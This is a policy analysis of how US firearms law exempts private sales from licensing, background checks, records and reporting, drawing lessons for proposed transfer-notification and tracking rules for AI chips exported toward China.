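# Private sales as a gap in transfer reporting: what firearms experience implies for AI chips

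## How transfer controls work and why private sales often fall outside them

A transfer control is a legal rule about how a good may pass from one holder to the next. Governments write such rules for goods, such as firearms, that most people may lawfully own but that do serious harm in some hands. The duties these rules impose tend to fall on dealers. The state can require a lot of dealers because it can inspect their premises, stock and paperwork and revoke their licenses. A private sale, meaning a sale by someone who neither has nor needs a dealer's license, often carries few or none of these duties.

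US firearms law is the best-studied case of that gap. A similar gap may be opening for the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, smugglers move them there anyway, and several proposals would make sellers or owners tell the government who has the chips or where they are. Small brokers and one-off resellers might escape such a rule much as private gun sellers escape the rules for dealers. Judging whether they would requires knowing which duties stop applying when a gun leaves the licensed trade.

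### Four separate duties

A law can require a seller to hold a license, run a check on the buyer, keep a record of the sale, or report the sale to the government. People tend to merge these four separate requirements when they talk about "background checks."

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires a federal license for anyone "engaged in the business" of making, importing or dealing in firearms. Courts and agencies have argued for decades over when that phrase covers an occasional seller. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the Justice Department agency that issues the licenses, requires fingerprints, a photograph and $200 from a dealer for the first three years. Willfully dealing without a license carries a sentence of up to five years in prison, as ATF (2024) noted in its rule defining "engaged in the business."

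Since 1998, dealers have had to query the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI runs, before handing a gun to an unlicensed buyer. According to *Firearms*, a guide for members of Congress (Cohen and Long, 2025), the buyer first fills in ATF Form 4473. NICS staff then compare the buyer's details with government records on nine classes of people who may not have guns, such as those with a felony-level conviction, and answer "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". If a delayed case has no final answer after three business days, the dealer may decide whether to go ahead.

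The record consists of the completed form and the dealer's log of guns acquired and sold, and both stay with the dealer. Since 2022, dealers have had to keep them for as long as they are in business. ATF now proposes to shorten that period to 20 or 30 years.

Dealers report little to the federal government about ordinary guns. They report multiple sales of handguns and of certain rifles, as well as thefts and losses, and they send ATF their old records when they close permanently. When a dealer sells one pistol to one customer, the dealer keeps a record of the buyer's name but files no report. The background check leaves no lasting federal record of the buyer either, because Congress requires the FBI to destroy an approved buyer's identifying information within 24 hours.

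### One gun, from maker to second buyer

Suppose a licensed manufacturer ships a pistol to a licensed shop. The manufacturer verifies the shop's license, and both log the serial number. When a customer buys the pistol, the sale requires the form, the NICS query and an entry in the shop's log. Up to this point, every seller has a federal license and every step leaves a paper record.

Two years later, the customer sells the pistol to an acquaintance in the same state. Federal law does not require a license, background check, record or report for this sale. The seller could not run a check alone, because only licensees may query NICS. According to ATF's *Do I Need a License to Buy and Sell Firearms?*, federal law does bar unlicensed sellers from selling to people from another state, or to anyone they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, cannot lawfully possess a gun. Both limits depend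 on what the seller knows about the buyer, and federal law does not require the seller to find out more.

The missing step shows up when police recover the pistol at a crime scene and ask ATF for a trace, a search through sale records by serial number. The trace runs from maker to shop to first buyer and stops. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), the proposal to shorten record-keeping, reports 614,995 traces in fiscal 2024, of which 464,325, about three quarters, succeeded. A trace succeeds if it identifies the first retail buyer, who may have parted with the gun long before police recovered it. Among guns traced from 2017 to 2021, the median time between the last known purchase and recovery was 1,293 days, or more than three years. In that time a gun could change hands repeatedly without leaving a federal record, since licensees' records, ATF wrote, "do not cover transfers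 on the secondary market".

The two acquaintances can close the gap voluntarily by going to a licensed dealer, who takes the pistol in, has the buyer fill in Form 4473 and runs the check. Some states require this under universal background check laws. In the same 2026 proposal, ATF would let dealers destroy the forms from most of these private sales after 90 days, reasoning that buyers and sellers who dislike a lasting record might otherwise skip the check.

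### Why lawmakers leave private sellers out

The oldest reason is gun rights. When Congress passed the 1968 act, it declared that it did not mean to place "undue or unnecessary Federal restrictions or burdens on law-abiding citizens", a passage still in the U.S. Code (2024). Congress repeated the declaration in 1986, citing the Second Amendment's right to bear arms and the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The 1986 law also excluded hobbyists and collectors who make occasional sales from the definition of a dealer.

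Privacy is hard to separate from gun rights. Gun owners' groups object less to any one check than to the list of owners that checks and forms could create together. NRA-ILA's *Out-of-Business Dealer Records Prompt Concerns of Backdoor Gun Registry* (2021), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, argued that if ATF changed its rules for keeping dealers' records and Congress also criminalized private transfers, owners would face a registry in all but name. Critics call this scaremongering. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, written for the gun-control group Everytown, described the argument as a claim that a registry leads inevitably to mass confiscation, and pointed out that four provisions of federal law already forbid a registry. But the NRA is right that the two changes are connected, because a registry that omits private sales goes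 out of date with every private resale. Keeping it accurate would require private sellers to report.

Objections to the burden of record-keeping come up mostly in disputes over dealers' paperwork. In 1985, ATF stopped requiring dealers to keep records permanently because traces used few old records, and it thought this didn't justify the burden on industry and government. The same objection is stronger for a person who sells one gun in ten years and has no system for keeping records.

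Checks on private sales are also hard to enforce. NRA-ILA's *Private Sales Restrictions and Gun Registration* (2013) argued that no check system will ever be truly universal. Even licensed sellers are rarely inspected. Cohen and Long report 132,383 active licensees and 8,689 compliance inspections in fiscal 2023, a rate at which the average licensee would be inspected about once every fifteen years. Licensees have known addresses and a legal duty to show inspectors their records, whereas ATF has no list of private sellers to inspect.

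The exemption is still politically contested. ATF's 2024 rule expanded who counts as a dealer, and in 2026 the agency proposed to undo much of it. ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) objected that the 2024 rule had begun to approach universal background checks by regulation.

### The federal limit on a gun registry

Congress has also restricted what the government may do with the records that do exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) sets out the four provisions:

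- A clause in ATF's budget, first attached for fiscal 1979 and permanent since 2012, stops the agency from spending money to consolidate or centralize dealers' sale records.
- The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 forbids new regulations that would move those records to a government facility or create "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions".
- The Brady Act of 1993, which led to NICS, forbids agencies to build a registry from its records, except of people whom the law bars from having guns.
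- A further budget clause, dating from fiscal 2004 and also permanent since 2012, contains the 24-hour destruction rule.

The budget clause of 1979 is directly relevant to chips because Congress used it to block a transfer reporting rule for guns. The Carter administration had proposed that dealers send ATF quarterly reports of their sales. The rule would have applied only to licensed dealers, and it never took effect, so no one learned how well it would have worked.

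The bans limit how ATF can trace firearms. By June 2025 it held about 1.3 billion images of records from dealers who had closed, which its staff can retrieve by serial number but cannot search by a person's name. Machine guns, silencers, short-barreled shotguns and a few other items are an exception. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, ATF keeps a central registry of these items and must approve transfers, even between two private owners. The federal government can therefore run a full reporting system for private transfers, and does so where Congress has wanted one. None of the four firearms bans applies to chips.

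### AI accelerators and the idea of a notification rule

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computing. Most are data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), which buyers get as single cards or inside servers. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began restricting exports of the most capable accelerators to China. The stated worry is their use in Chinese military and intelligence work.

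BIS wants to know who holds these chips because many end up where its rules forbid them. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Buyers can afford large orders. One smuggler reportedly handled servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. Chips also went through an offshore gap in the Commerce Department's rules, and their number over roughly a year was also uncertain when the department issued guidance on the gap in May 2026. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, gave only one supply-chain source's figure of hundreds of thousands.

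A chip notification rule would give the government this missing information by requiring someone to report when accelerators change owner or location. Grunewald and Fist drafted a version that covers transfers involving a foreign party or place and has BIS keep the reports in a database. Such a rule corresponds to the fourth duty, reporting, which US gun law mostly lacks.

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which concerns where a chip is, not who owns it. In November 2026 the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense act. It would allow tracking by inspection, company attestation, or a signal the chip sends in answer to a "ping". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially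 infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. If Foster is right, this is a large difference from firearms, because an ordinary pistol cannot signal its location.

### One server, from maker to reseller

For example, Nvidia might sell chips to a company that assembles servers, such as Supermicro. That company puts the chips in a server and sells it, perhaps through a distributor, to a cloud business in the United States. Some years later, the cloud business replaces its equipment and sells the server to a reseller.

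Export law has no general equivalent of the gun dealer's license, because BIS licenses transactions rather than sellers. For China, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains, the license covers exports from the United States, reexports from a third country and transfers within a foreign country. The server has had three or four owners, but every sale so far was domestic, so the export rules have required no license or report. Unlike the private gun seller, each company presumably has invoices, but BIS does not receive them.

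The reseller then finds a buyer abroad, who passes the server on toward China. A license is required by that last step at the latest. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens at about this stage, after distributors have sold the hardware on, and that the chip firms often do not know where it goes. They partly blame the law. Criminal penalties apply only to willful violations, and BIS can fine companies that did not know about a violation but is reportedly reluctant to, so a seller has an incentive not to ask where the hardware is going. Private gun sellers are in much the same position, because they must avoid only buyers they know or have reason to believe are barred.

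Even the reports that exporters already make would not help find this server. Under the January 2026 rule that opened a case-by-case path for some chips to China, an applicant must state how many units of the model it has sold to US customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). That gives BIS a total without names or serial numbers. The Chip Security Act would not cover the domestic sales either, because the committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) applies to chips exported, reexported or transferred "to or within a foreign country".

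### Exemption, non-compliance and undetectability

When a gun or a server is found with someone who shouldn't have it and no records show how it got there, there are three possible causes, which look alike to outsiders.

A private sale may go unrecorded because the law exempts it. A pistol owner who sells to an acquaintance in a state with no rule of its own has broken no law, and only a change in the law would produce a record. A sale may also go unrecorded because the seller ignored a law that covers it, as when someone in a state with a universal background check law sells without going through a dealer. Changing the statute does little about this kind of non-compliance.

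Violations are also hard to detect, a separate problem that contributes to non-compliance. If ATF traces the pistol and the first buyer claims to have sold it years ago, an investigator with no record of that sale has little evidence of whether or when it took place, or whether the seller followed the law. Some of this lack of records is deliberate. *Retention of Sales Background Check Records*, from Giffords, another gun-control group, argues that patterns in check records could expose corrupt dealers who enter a clean name in place of the real buyer's. The 24-hour rule requires the destruction of the records that would show these patterns.

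The fact that sellers are private explains only part of the gap. A person selling one gun has no books, no inspector and no license to lose, and may well comply less than a shop would. But a shop also faces a check that private sellers do not, because any of the roughly 600,000 traces a year may lead to a request for one of its records, and ATF can revoke its license if it does not respond. Sellers of used servers are mostly companies with accounts and contracts, but the government does not record their domestic sales either.

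Private sales may go unreported because the law exempts the sellers, because small sellers ignore the duty to report, or because nobody can detect a missing report. The cause determines what a notification rule for chips must contain. If the law exempts some sellers, rewording who must report can close the gap. If small sellers tend to ignore the duty however it is worded, BIS needs some leverage over them, such as a supplier that will cut them off. If missing reports can't be detected, BIS needs something to compare the reports against, such as a ledger of serial numbers that starts at the factory or a signal from the chip.

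## Legal texts: when an occasional seller becomes a dealer

Lawmakers can reword a law to cover sellers it leaves out, but they then have to specify which sellers they mean. Since 1968, US gun law has used the phrase "engaged in the business" to try to do this. Congress has defined the phrase twice. ATF tried to define it more precisely in 2024, but a federal court threw out that attempt in 2026.

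### From "livelihood and profit" to "profit"

The 1968 act did not define "engaged in the business". In 1979 ATF asked the public how to define it and received 844 comments, about two thirds of which favored having a definition. Suggestions for a threshold ranged from "more than one" to "more than 100" sales a year. ATF adopted none of them because, according to its 2024 rule, sellers could have stayed under any threshold, avoided the license and kept no records for tracing.

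Under the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986, a dealer had to put time and work into selling guns as a regular business, do it mainly for "livelihood and profit", and make that profit by repeatedly buying guns and reselling them. A person who sells thirty guns without having bought them for resale does not meet the last condition. The act also expressly excluded anyone who sells all or part of a personal collection.

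The word "livelihood" caused trouble because, read literally, it exempted a person with a salary who bought and resold guns at weekends, which Congress had not intended. According to the committee report on the bill, part-time sellers, and people whose main income came from elsewhere, would still need a license if their main aim in selling guns was profit. Courts did not settle on a numerical threshold either. In a leading case from 2011, *United States v. Tyson*, a federal appeals court listed several factors: how many guns the person sold and how often, where and under what conditions, how the seller behaved, the prices and types of gun, and the seller's intent. The list was open-ended, and the court did not rank the factors.

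The push to change the wording came after a 2019 shooting in Midland and Odessa, Texas. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Revising Regulations Defining ‘Engaged in the Business’”* (2026) recounts that the gunman, who shot 32 people and killed seven of them, had failed a background check at a licensed dealer, then found an unlicensed seller online who sold him a rifle without a check. In June 2022 Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which replaced the words about livelihood with "to predominantly earn a profit". Under the act, the seller's intent must be mainly "pecuniary gain" rather than other aims, such as improving or selling off a collection.

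Congress kept the rest of the 1986 definition, including the time and labor, the repeated buying and reselling, and the exclusion for hobbyists. The amendment therefore did little more than remove the defense that the seller had another job. The old wording may not have been the obstacle in the case that prompted the change. By January 2021, well before the amendment, the man who sold the Midland-Odessa rifle had been sentenced for unlicensed dealing under the 1986 definition. That definition had not, however, led him to get a license and run the check.

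### The 2024 rule and its presumptions

A seller still could not tell from the 2022 definition how many sales would make them a dealer. ATF's rule, which took effect on May 20, 2024, kept the intent test and added a list of rebuttable presumptions. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court or agency draws from certain facts unless the other side produces evidence against it.

Under the rule, ATF could presume that people were dealing if they repeatedly resold guns, or offered them for resale, within 30 days of buying them. The period was a year if the guns were new, or like new in their original packaging, or all of the same make and model. The rule also listed seven circumstances in which ATF could presume an intent to profit, such as signing up for card processing or other business payment services to take repeated payments for guns. It set no minimum number of sales.

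Suppose someone buys three pistols on March 1 and advertises them on March 20. Under the statute alone, ATF has to show that the buyer meant to resell them for profit as part of a regular trade. Because dates are much easier to prove than motives, the presumption would help ATF. It could start from the purchase dates and the advertisements, and the seller would have to offer another explanation. The rule listed several acceptable explanations, such as liquidating an inheritance or making occasional sales to improve a collection.

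The presumptions applied only in civil and administrative proceedings, for instance when the government wanted to keep guns it had seized or refuse someone a license. In a criminal trial, prosecutors still had to prove every element of the offense.

The rule also dealt with two kinds of stock that could pass for private property. It excluded guns bought mainly for self-protection from the definition of a "personal collection". It also restricted sales by former dealers. Some dealers who lost their licenses had moved unsold inventory into a personal collection and then sold it without background checks, which gun-control groups call the fire-sale loophole. The rule gave former dealers 30 days to dispose of the stock, after which they could make only occasional sales to licensees. Any business with reporting duties could use a similar loophole if it were able to reclassify its inventory as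 its own equipment.

### How the rule fell

Texas, three other states, four advocacy groups and one individual challenged the rule in federal court in Amarillo. In June 2024 the judge barred ATF from enforcing it against them. He found that several of the presumptions contradicted the statute, including one that covered people who merely showed they were willing and able to buy and resell guns. In his view the presumptions "flip the statute on its head" because owners would have to prove their innocence. A judge in Kansas declined to block the rule that July, but in September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, in *Butler v. Bondi* (2025), agreed with two private sellers and the NRA that ATF had exceeded its authority.

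The Biden administration had appealed the Texas injunction. The Trump administration reviewed the rule and dropped the appeal in April 2026. The government's *Motion to Dismiss Appeal* (Raab, Hinshelwood and Hazel, 2026) explained that a replacement was on its way and that it was "not appropriate to continue". ATF published the proposed replacement on May 6. It would delete all the presumptions and restore the statutory test almost word for word, but keep some smaller provisions, including an exemption for auctioneers who help sell off estates.

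ATF then asked the Texas judge to pause the case until it had finished, but he refused. The *Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) vacated the rule on June 12. The earlier injunction had protected only the people and states that sued, but once a court vacates a rule, the agency cannot apply it to anyone. Fifteen states had asked to defend the rule in ATF's place. The judge turned them away, partly because ATF was already getting rid of it.

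In July the Justice Department asked the court to leave in place the parts of the rule that the replacement relied on. NRA-ILA's *Biden-Era “Engaged in the Business” Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026) reports that the judge denied the request on August 13, having concluded that ATF would never have issued the rule without the provisions he had struck down. According to NRA-ILA, ATF had conceded in court that the rule "had one goal: universal background checks". This seems to conflict with ATF's own May proposal, which said it was incorrect to suggest that the previous administration had used the rule to try to establish such checks. The concession made it hard to argue that any part of the rule had a separate purpose.

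ATF has since appealed. *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026), a critical account on a gun-rights site, quotes the agency's director, Robert Cekada, as wanting to drop the presumptions but keep provisions that give "practical clarity", such as the definitions of "purchase" and "sale". In mid-October ATF was still reviewing comments on its replacement rule.

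None of this repealed the 2022 definition or the crime of unlicensed dealing. In its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, ATF expects no effect on its trafficking prosecutions, because its power to bring them comes from the statute. But the statute is now being challenged too. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Deare* (2026) that the Second Amendment's text covers the sale of firearms, as the government had conceded at oral argument. Jeremiah Deare was appealing a 97-month sentence for conspiring to deal without a license and for false statements about dealers' records. The court did not strike down the license requirement, but it vacated the lower court's refusal to dismiss the indictment and sent the case back. The usual next question is whether the requirement fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. If it eventually fails that test,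 the distinction between dealers and private sellers of guns could lose its legal force, at least in that circuit; chip sellers have no equivalent amendment to invoke.

### Did the presumptions do anything?

In 2026, ATF argued against its own presumptions, partly because it considered them unnecessary. If someone buys ten handguns of one model to resell for profit and starts selling them at a flea market three days later, ATF considers that person a dealer under the statute alone, from the first repeated sales. In 2024, the agency had insisted that the presumptions shifted only the burden of production, meaning that the seller had to come forward with some evidence while the government still had to prove its case. ATF now argued that shifting this burden added nothing, because the listed facts were already enough to support a finding against a seller who stayed silent. If the presumptions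 did add something, they must have shifted the burden of proof itself, which would be unfair.

This is a good argument about litigation, but Everytown replied that litigation was not the presumptions' main purpose. They were meant to help sellers know when to get a license, and if they worked, fewer cases would need to reach a hearing. An informal survey of ATF's field offices found no civil proceeding in which anyone had cited the presumptions, but on that view the finding proves little. Everytown wanted ATF to "mend, not end" them by rewriting any that conflicted with the statute and stating more clearly that the burden of proof stayed with the government. It pointed out that ATF does not object to presumptions elsewhere, since a proposal on restoring gun rights to people who have lost them uses several.

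Gun-rights groups felt accused by the same presumptions. In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Stay* (2026), the Texas plaintiffs complained that the rule made them "presumed criminals" for lawful private sales. That overstates the rule, since the presumptions did not apply in criminal trials. But unlicensed dealing is also a crime, and a seller could lose guns over a civil finding of it without a jury trial.

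What happened to the number of licenses? ATF had expected more sellers to apply. Instead, applications for the ordinary dealer's license kept falling:

| Fiscal year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 7,445 | 5,619 | 4,544 | 4,350 | 4,160 |
| Licensed dealers | 52,993 | 52,173 | 50,314 | 47,776 | 46,072 |

ATF took these figures as proof that the rule had failed. The figures rule out a large surge but cannot exclude a modest effect, because the decline began years earlier and there is no comparison group. The rule also never had an uninterrupted test, because the injunction, which covered four states, came within a month of the rule taking effect. Everytown added that gun sales were falling, and that sellers may have held off after the November 2024 election because they expected the rule to disappear.

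Everytown also suggested that some unlicensed dealers had stopped selling rather than get the license they should have had. NRA-ILA believes that people stopped selling too, and even claims that the rule "effectively banned private firearms sales", but it describes them as law-abiding owners afraid of prosecution. ATF's proposal allows for both possibilities. Nobody has counted either group, so the rule's main effect, if it had one, is unknown.

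Everytown's strongest figures are about harm. Unlicensed sellers were involved in nearly 41 percent of the trafficking investigations that ATF opened between 2017 and 2021, and they trafficked more than 68,000 guns. About 16 percent of those cases were linked to at least one shooting. But all these investigations began under the 1986 definition. If ATF could already pursue most of these sellers for unlicensed dealing, then the sellers were ignoring existing law, and a wider definition would have changed little. In that case, the figures bear more on enforcement than on how the law should define a dealer.

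### Counting sales instead

A fixed sales threshold would spare sellers the guesswork, and other laws use one. The INFORM Consumers Act, a federal law in force since 2023, targets stolen and counterfeit goods on online marketplaces. It treats a seller as "high-volume" after at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products, worth at least $5,000 in total, in any continuous twelve months of the previous two years. The marketplace must then collect and verify the seller's details. The Texas Transportation Code sets a much lower threshold for vehicles, letting people sell fewer than five of one type in a calendar year without a dealer's license, provided the vehicles are owned and registered in their own names.

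Both laws set numerical thresholds, so sellers can tell whether they are covered, and anyone who wants to avoid coverage can stay just below the threshold. The Texas count restarts each January, so a person could sell four cars in December and four more a few weeks later. A couple could sell four each. The INFORM Act counts sales on each marketplace separately, and only those for which the marketplace handled the payment. Someone could therefore make 150 sales on each of three sites, 450 in total, without being a high-volume seller on any of them.

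ATF had this kind of avoidance in mind when it declined to set a numerical threshold after its 1979 request for comments. It could only predict how gun sellers would respond, because gun law has never had such a threshold. The prediction is plausible because avoidance would be easy.

A sales threshold also works only if someone counts the sales. Texas has title and registration records for cars, and online marketplaces have records of their sales. Private gun sales have no such record. If Congress required a license from the fifth sale, an investigator who found a seller with one gun on a table usually could not tell whether it was the seller's second sale that year or the twentieth. Used AI chips fall in between, because the sellers have invoices but BIS does not see them. A rule that exempted small sellers of chips would rely on the sellers' own figures unless BIS could get the count from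 a manufacturer or shipping records.

The intent standard fails differently, because sellers cannot always tell whether it covers them. ATF acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between personal sales and a business, and that two sales can make someone a dealer while fifty may not. Honest sellers who are unsure may give up sales that the law allows. The two private sellers in the Alabama case told the court that the rule had stymied their plans to trade with acquaintances and people they met at gun shows. Criminal law gives confused sellers some protection, because prosecutors must show that an unlicensed dealer knew the conduct was unlawful. But this also protects dishonest sellers, who can claim the same confusion, and a vaguer test makes that claim more believable.

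### An heir, a hobbyist and a one-time seller

Suppose Congress applied the Texas number to guns and required a license starting with the fifth gun a person sells in a calendar year. The cases of three sellers show how much this rule would differ from the present standard.

The first inherits fifty guns and wants to sell them all. Under the statute the heir is not a dealer, because someone who inherits guns has not bought them for resale. The 2024 rule said so explicitly, and Everytown objected that repealing it would also remove that reassurance. Some doubt remains, because a real dealer can make the same claim. In *United States v. Brenner* (2012), a defendant argued that he was liquidating his own collection. The court was unconvinced, citing among other things his profit margins, his secretive sales and his references to guns that were "coming in" or "brand new". The heir fares much worse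 under the fixed number, because selling fifty guns at four a year would take thirteen years.

Exempting the heir is fair, but it does not help tracing, because the fifty guns go to strangers and leave no federal record, just as they would if the heir were a trafficker. The equivalent for chips is a cloud company that goes bankrupt or replaces its equipment and sells thousands of accelerators it bought for its own use. Because the company is not in the business of reselling chips, a notification rule that borrowed the firearms test would exempt it, even though one such sale could move more hardware than a small broker handles in years.

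Suppose a hobbyist sells one gun a month, each time buying a pistol, shooting it for a few weeks and selling it to pay for the next. The statute protects "occasional" sales for a hobby, and ATF accepts that collectors may buy and sell repeatedly if their main purpose is to improve the collection. A hobbyist who roughly breaks even is probably safe. One who clears $100 each time is harder to classify, and is in a weaker position since the 2022 amendment because having a day job no longer helps. Under the 2024 rule, regular resale within 30 days would have triggered the presumption, and the hobbyist would have had to explain the sales. Under the five-gun threshold, the hobbyist clearly needs a license in May, but could easily avoid the requirement by selling the next four guns in a spouse's name.

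A seller who buys one rifle for $1,000 and soon resells it for $3,000 is plainly seeking profit, but the sales aren't repetitive, and courts have held that an isolated sale ordinarily isn't enough for a conviction. In *United States v. King* (2013), however, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had tried to sell a single gun, because he told the buyer that he could purchase others for resale. A threshold based on a fixed number of sales exempts both sellers because it doesn't take such offers into account.

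This exemption does little harm for guns, because a single sale usually transfers a single gun. It would do much more harm for chips. The smuggler in Grunewald and Fist's account handled 2,400 chips, which could be sold in one transaction. A test that looks for repeated sales, or a threshold that counts sales, could miss that transaction. One chip proposal includes a threshold of 100 items, which would catch it but would give the seller a reason to divide the order among several companies. A person splitting up gun sales has a limited number of relatives to sell through, but a company with chips to sell at $50,000 each can register as many new companies as it needs. A numerical exemption would therefore have to add together the sales of all companies under the same control.

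## Surveys: how many guns change hands without a background check

How much the private-sale exemption matters depends partly on how many guns are sold under it. Federal records cannot be used to count these sales, because exempt sales leave no federal record. Researchers have instead asked gun owners how they got their latest gun and prisoners how they got the one they carried during their crime, and the two groups give very different answers.

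### The 40 percent figure

For two decades, American politicians repeated that 40 percent of gun sales happen without a background check. The figure comes from a telephone survey in late 1994, which Cook and Ludwig (1996) reported in *Guns in America*. The survey reached 2,568 adults, of whom 789 owned guns. The 40 percent figure is based on the 251 owners who had acquired a gun in the previous two years.

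The interviewers asked the recent acquirers whether their latest gun had come from a federally licensed dealer, not whether there had been a background check. About 60 percent said it had come from a dealer, and people who cited the survey assumed that the other 40 percent had no check. The true share without a check could be higher or lower. The Trace, a news site that covers guns, notes that the federal check system only started in 1994, so many of the dealer sales in the survey's two-year window cannot have involved a federal check. On the other hand, someone who bought a pistol from a neighbor may have shown a state permit or completed the sale at a dealer's counter, and that pistol would still be counted as unchecked.

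A few respondents also contradicted themselves, naming a licensed dealer as the source and then describing the source as a relative or an acquaintance. *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks* (Miller, Hepburn and Azrael, 2017) revisited the question and put the result at 36 to 43 percent, depending on which of these cases are included. The original report gave no confidence interval for the 40 percent, but even a simple random sample of 251 people would have a margin of sampling error of about six points either way. Cook and Ludwig's survey also had a response rate of only 44 or 59 percent, depending on the definition.

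Politicians then described the figure as a share of gun sales. Check Your Fact's *Almost 50% Of Gun Sales Do Not Happen Through Federally Licensed Dealers* (2017) pointed out that the survey covered every way of getting a gun, including gifts, inheritances and trades. Hillary Clinton went further at a rally in October 2015 and attributed the whole 40 percent to gun shows and online sales. Estimates of unreported chip sales could go wrong in the same way if they assumed that large distributors report and small brokers do not. Researchers have to ask whether anyone filed a report, rather than infer it from who the seller is.

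### What owners said in 2015

In April 2015, Miller and colleagues surveyed gun owners through an online panel that the survey firm GfK had recruited by random sampling from US adults. The researchers asked owners whether, as far as they knew, they had undergone a background check when they got their latest gun, and whether the seller had asked to see a firearm license or permit. They counted a yes to either question as a check. In November, GfK asked the same owners when they had acquired the gun, and 1,613 replied.

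The results below are for guns acquired in the two years before the survey. The 95 percent confidence interval shows the uncertainty in each figure due to chance in drawing the sample.

| How the owner got the gun | Share without a check | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any way, including gifts and inheritance | 22% | 16–27% |
| Any purchase | 13% | 8–18% |
| Private purchase | 50% | 35–65% |
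| Private purchase, state without a private-sale law | 57% | 40–75% |
| Private purchase, state with such a law | 26% | 5–47% |
| Purchase from a friend or acquaintance | 77% | 62–92% |
| Online purchase | 45% | 9–82% |

The 13 percent figure is the best starting point for estimating how many *sales* happen without a check. When Senator Bernie Sanders said in 2018 that 40 percent of guns "are sold without any background checks", FactCheck.org's *Sanders Uses Stale Gun Sales Stat* put the real figure at a third of that. The 22 percent figure is more useful for considering a law that would also cover gifts.

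Both numbers are shares of owners, not guns. The survey counted each owner once, by their latest gun, so a person who bought ten pistols in 2014 appears once. According to Northeastern University's *1 in 5 US gun owners obtained firearm without background check*, Miller's group had estimated that 3 percent of the population owns half of all privately held guns. If those heavy buyers mostly use shops, the unchecked share of guns is lower than 22 percent, and if they mostly trade with each other, it is higher. This problem would be much worse in a similar survey of AI chip owners, which would count a firm that bought eight accelerators the same as a firm that bought eight thousand.

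About 29 percent of the owners had acquired their latest gun in the two-year window, so the 22 percent is based on roughly 470 people, and the figures further down the table are based on far fewer. The 45 percent for online purchases has an interval about as wide as a random sample of seven buyers would give, which makes it almost uninformative. News reports repeated the figure without the interval.

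Among the owners surveyed, 148 gave no opinion or did not know whether they had undergone a check, and 23 of those had acquired their latest gun in the two-year window. The researchers estimated these answers statistically from those of similar owners. The headline figure would have been 18 percent if they had counted all of them as checked and 26 percent if they had counted all of them as unchecked.

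Errors from poor memory or dishonest answers are harder to bound. Miller and colleagues emphasize the last two years because people remember recent purchases better, and they argue that respondents are franker online than on the phone. But a buyer who skipped a check required by state law has a reason to say it took place, which would make the 22 percent too low. Only about 14 percent of the eligible people GfK approached had joined the panel, and 55 percent of the members invited to this survey completed it. Weighting can correct for age or region, but it can do little about gun owners who distrust surveys or people who hold a gun illegally and would rather not discuss it.

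### Did unchecked transfers become rarer?

The fall from 40 to 22 percent looks like progress. Miller and colleagues thought the change in wording was unlikely to explain it, though Miller told the university's news office that it was unclear how much of the decline came from the different questions. The researchers also pointed to a trend in their own survey. Among owners who got their latest gun more than five years earlier, 57 percent had done so without a check (interval 53 to 62), compared with 31 percent of those who got theirs two to five years earlier.

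That trend is weaker evidence than it looks. People whose latest gun is more than five years old seldom acquire guns, and may well have inherited that one. The Trace reports that 60 percent of this group had bought their gun, compared with 80 percent of the recent acquirers. Some of the older guns were also acquired before 1994, when there was no federal background check. There has probably been a real decline, partly because more people now buy from shops, but its size is unknown.

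Gun-rights groups welcomed the lower number. NRA-ILA's *40 Percent Myth Further Debunked by Suspiciously-timed Harvard Report* (2017) said that it should "finally lay to rest" the old 40 percent figure. When PolitiFact asked Cook whether the new paper was the "stake in the heart" for the 40 percent figure, he answered "Exactly." But he told The Trace that the new number helped the case for universal checks, because a country that already checks most transfers can cover the rest more cheaply. One objection is that covering the rest would also achieve less, unless the unchecked transfers are the ones that supply criminals.

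### States with and without private-sale laws

In states that did not regulate private sales, 57 percent of private buyers got their guns without a background check, compared with 26 percent in states that did. The gap is 31 points, but the two intervals imply a margin of about 27 points, so true gaps of 5 and 55 points would both fit the data. The estimate for states with laws is the less precise one, because it carries about as much information as a random sample of 17 buyers. The share without a check was probably lower in those states, but the laws may not be the cause, since states that pass them may also have owners who are more willing to use a dealer.

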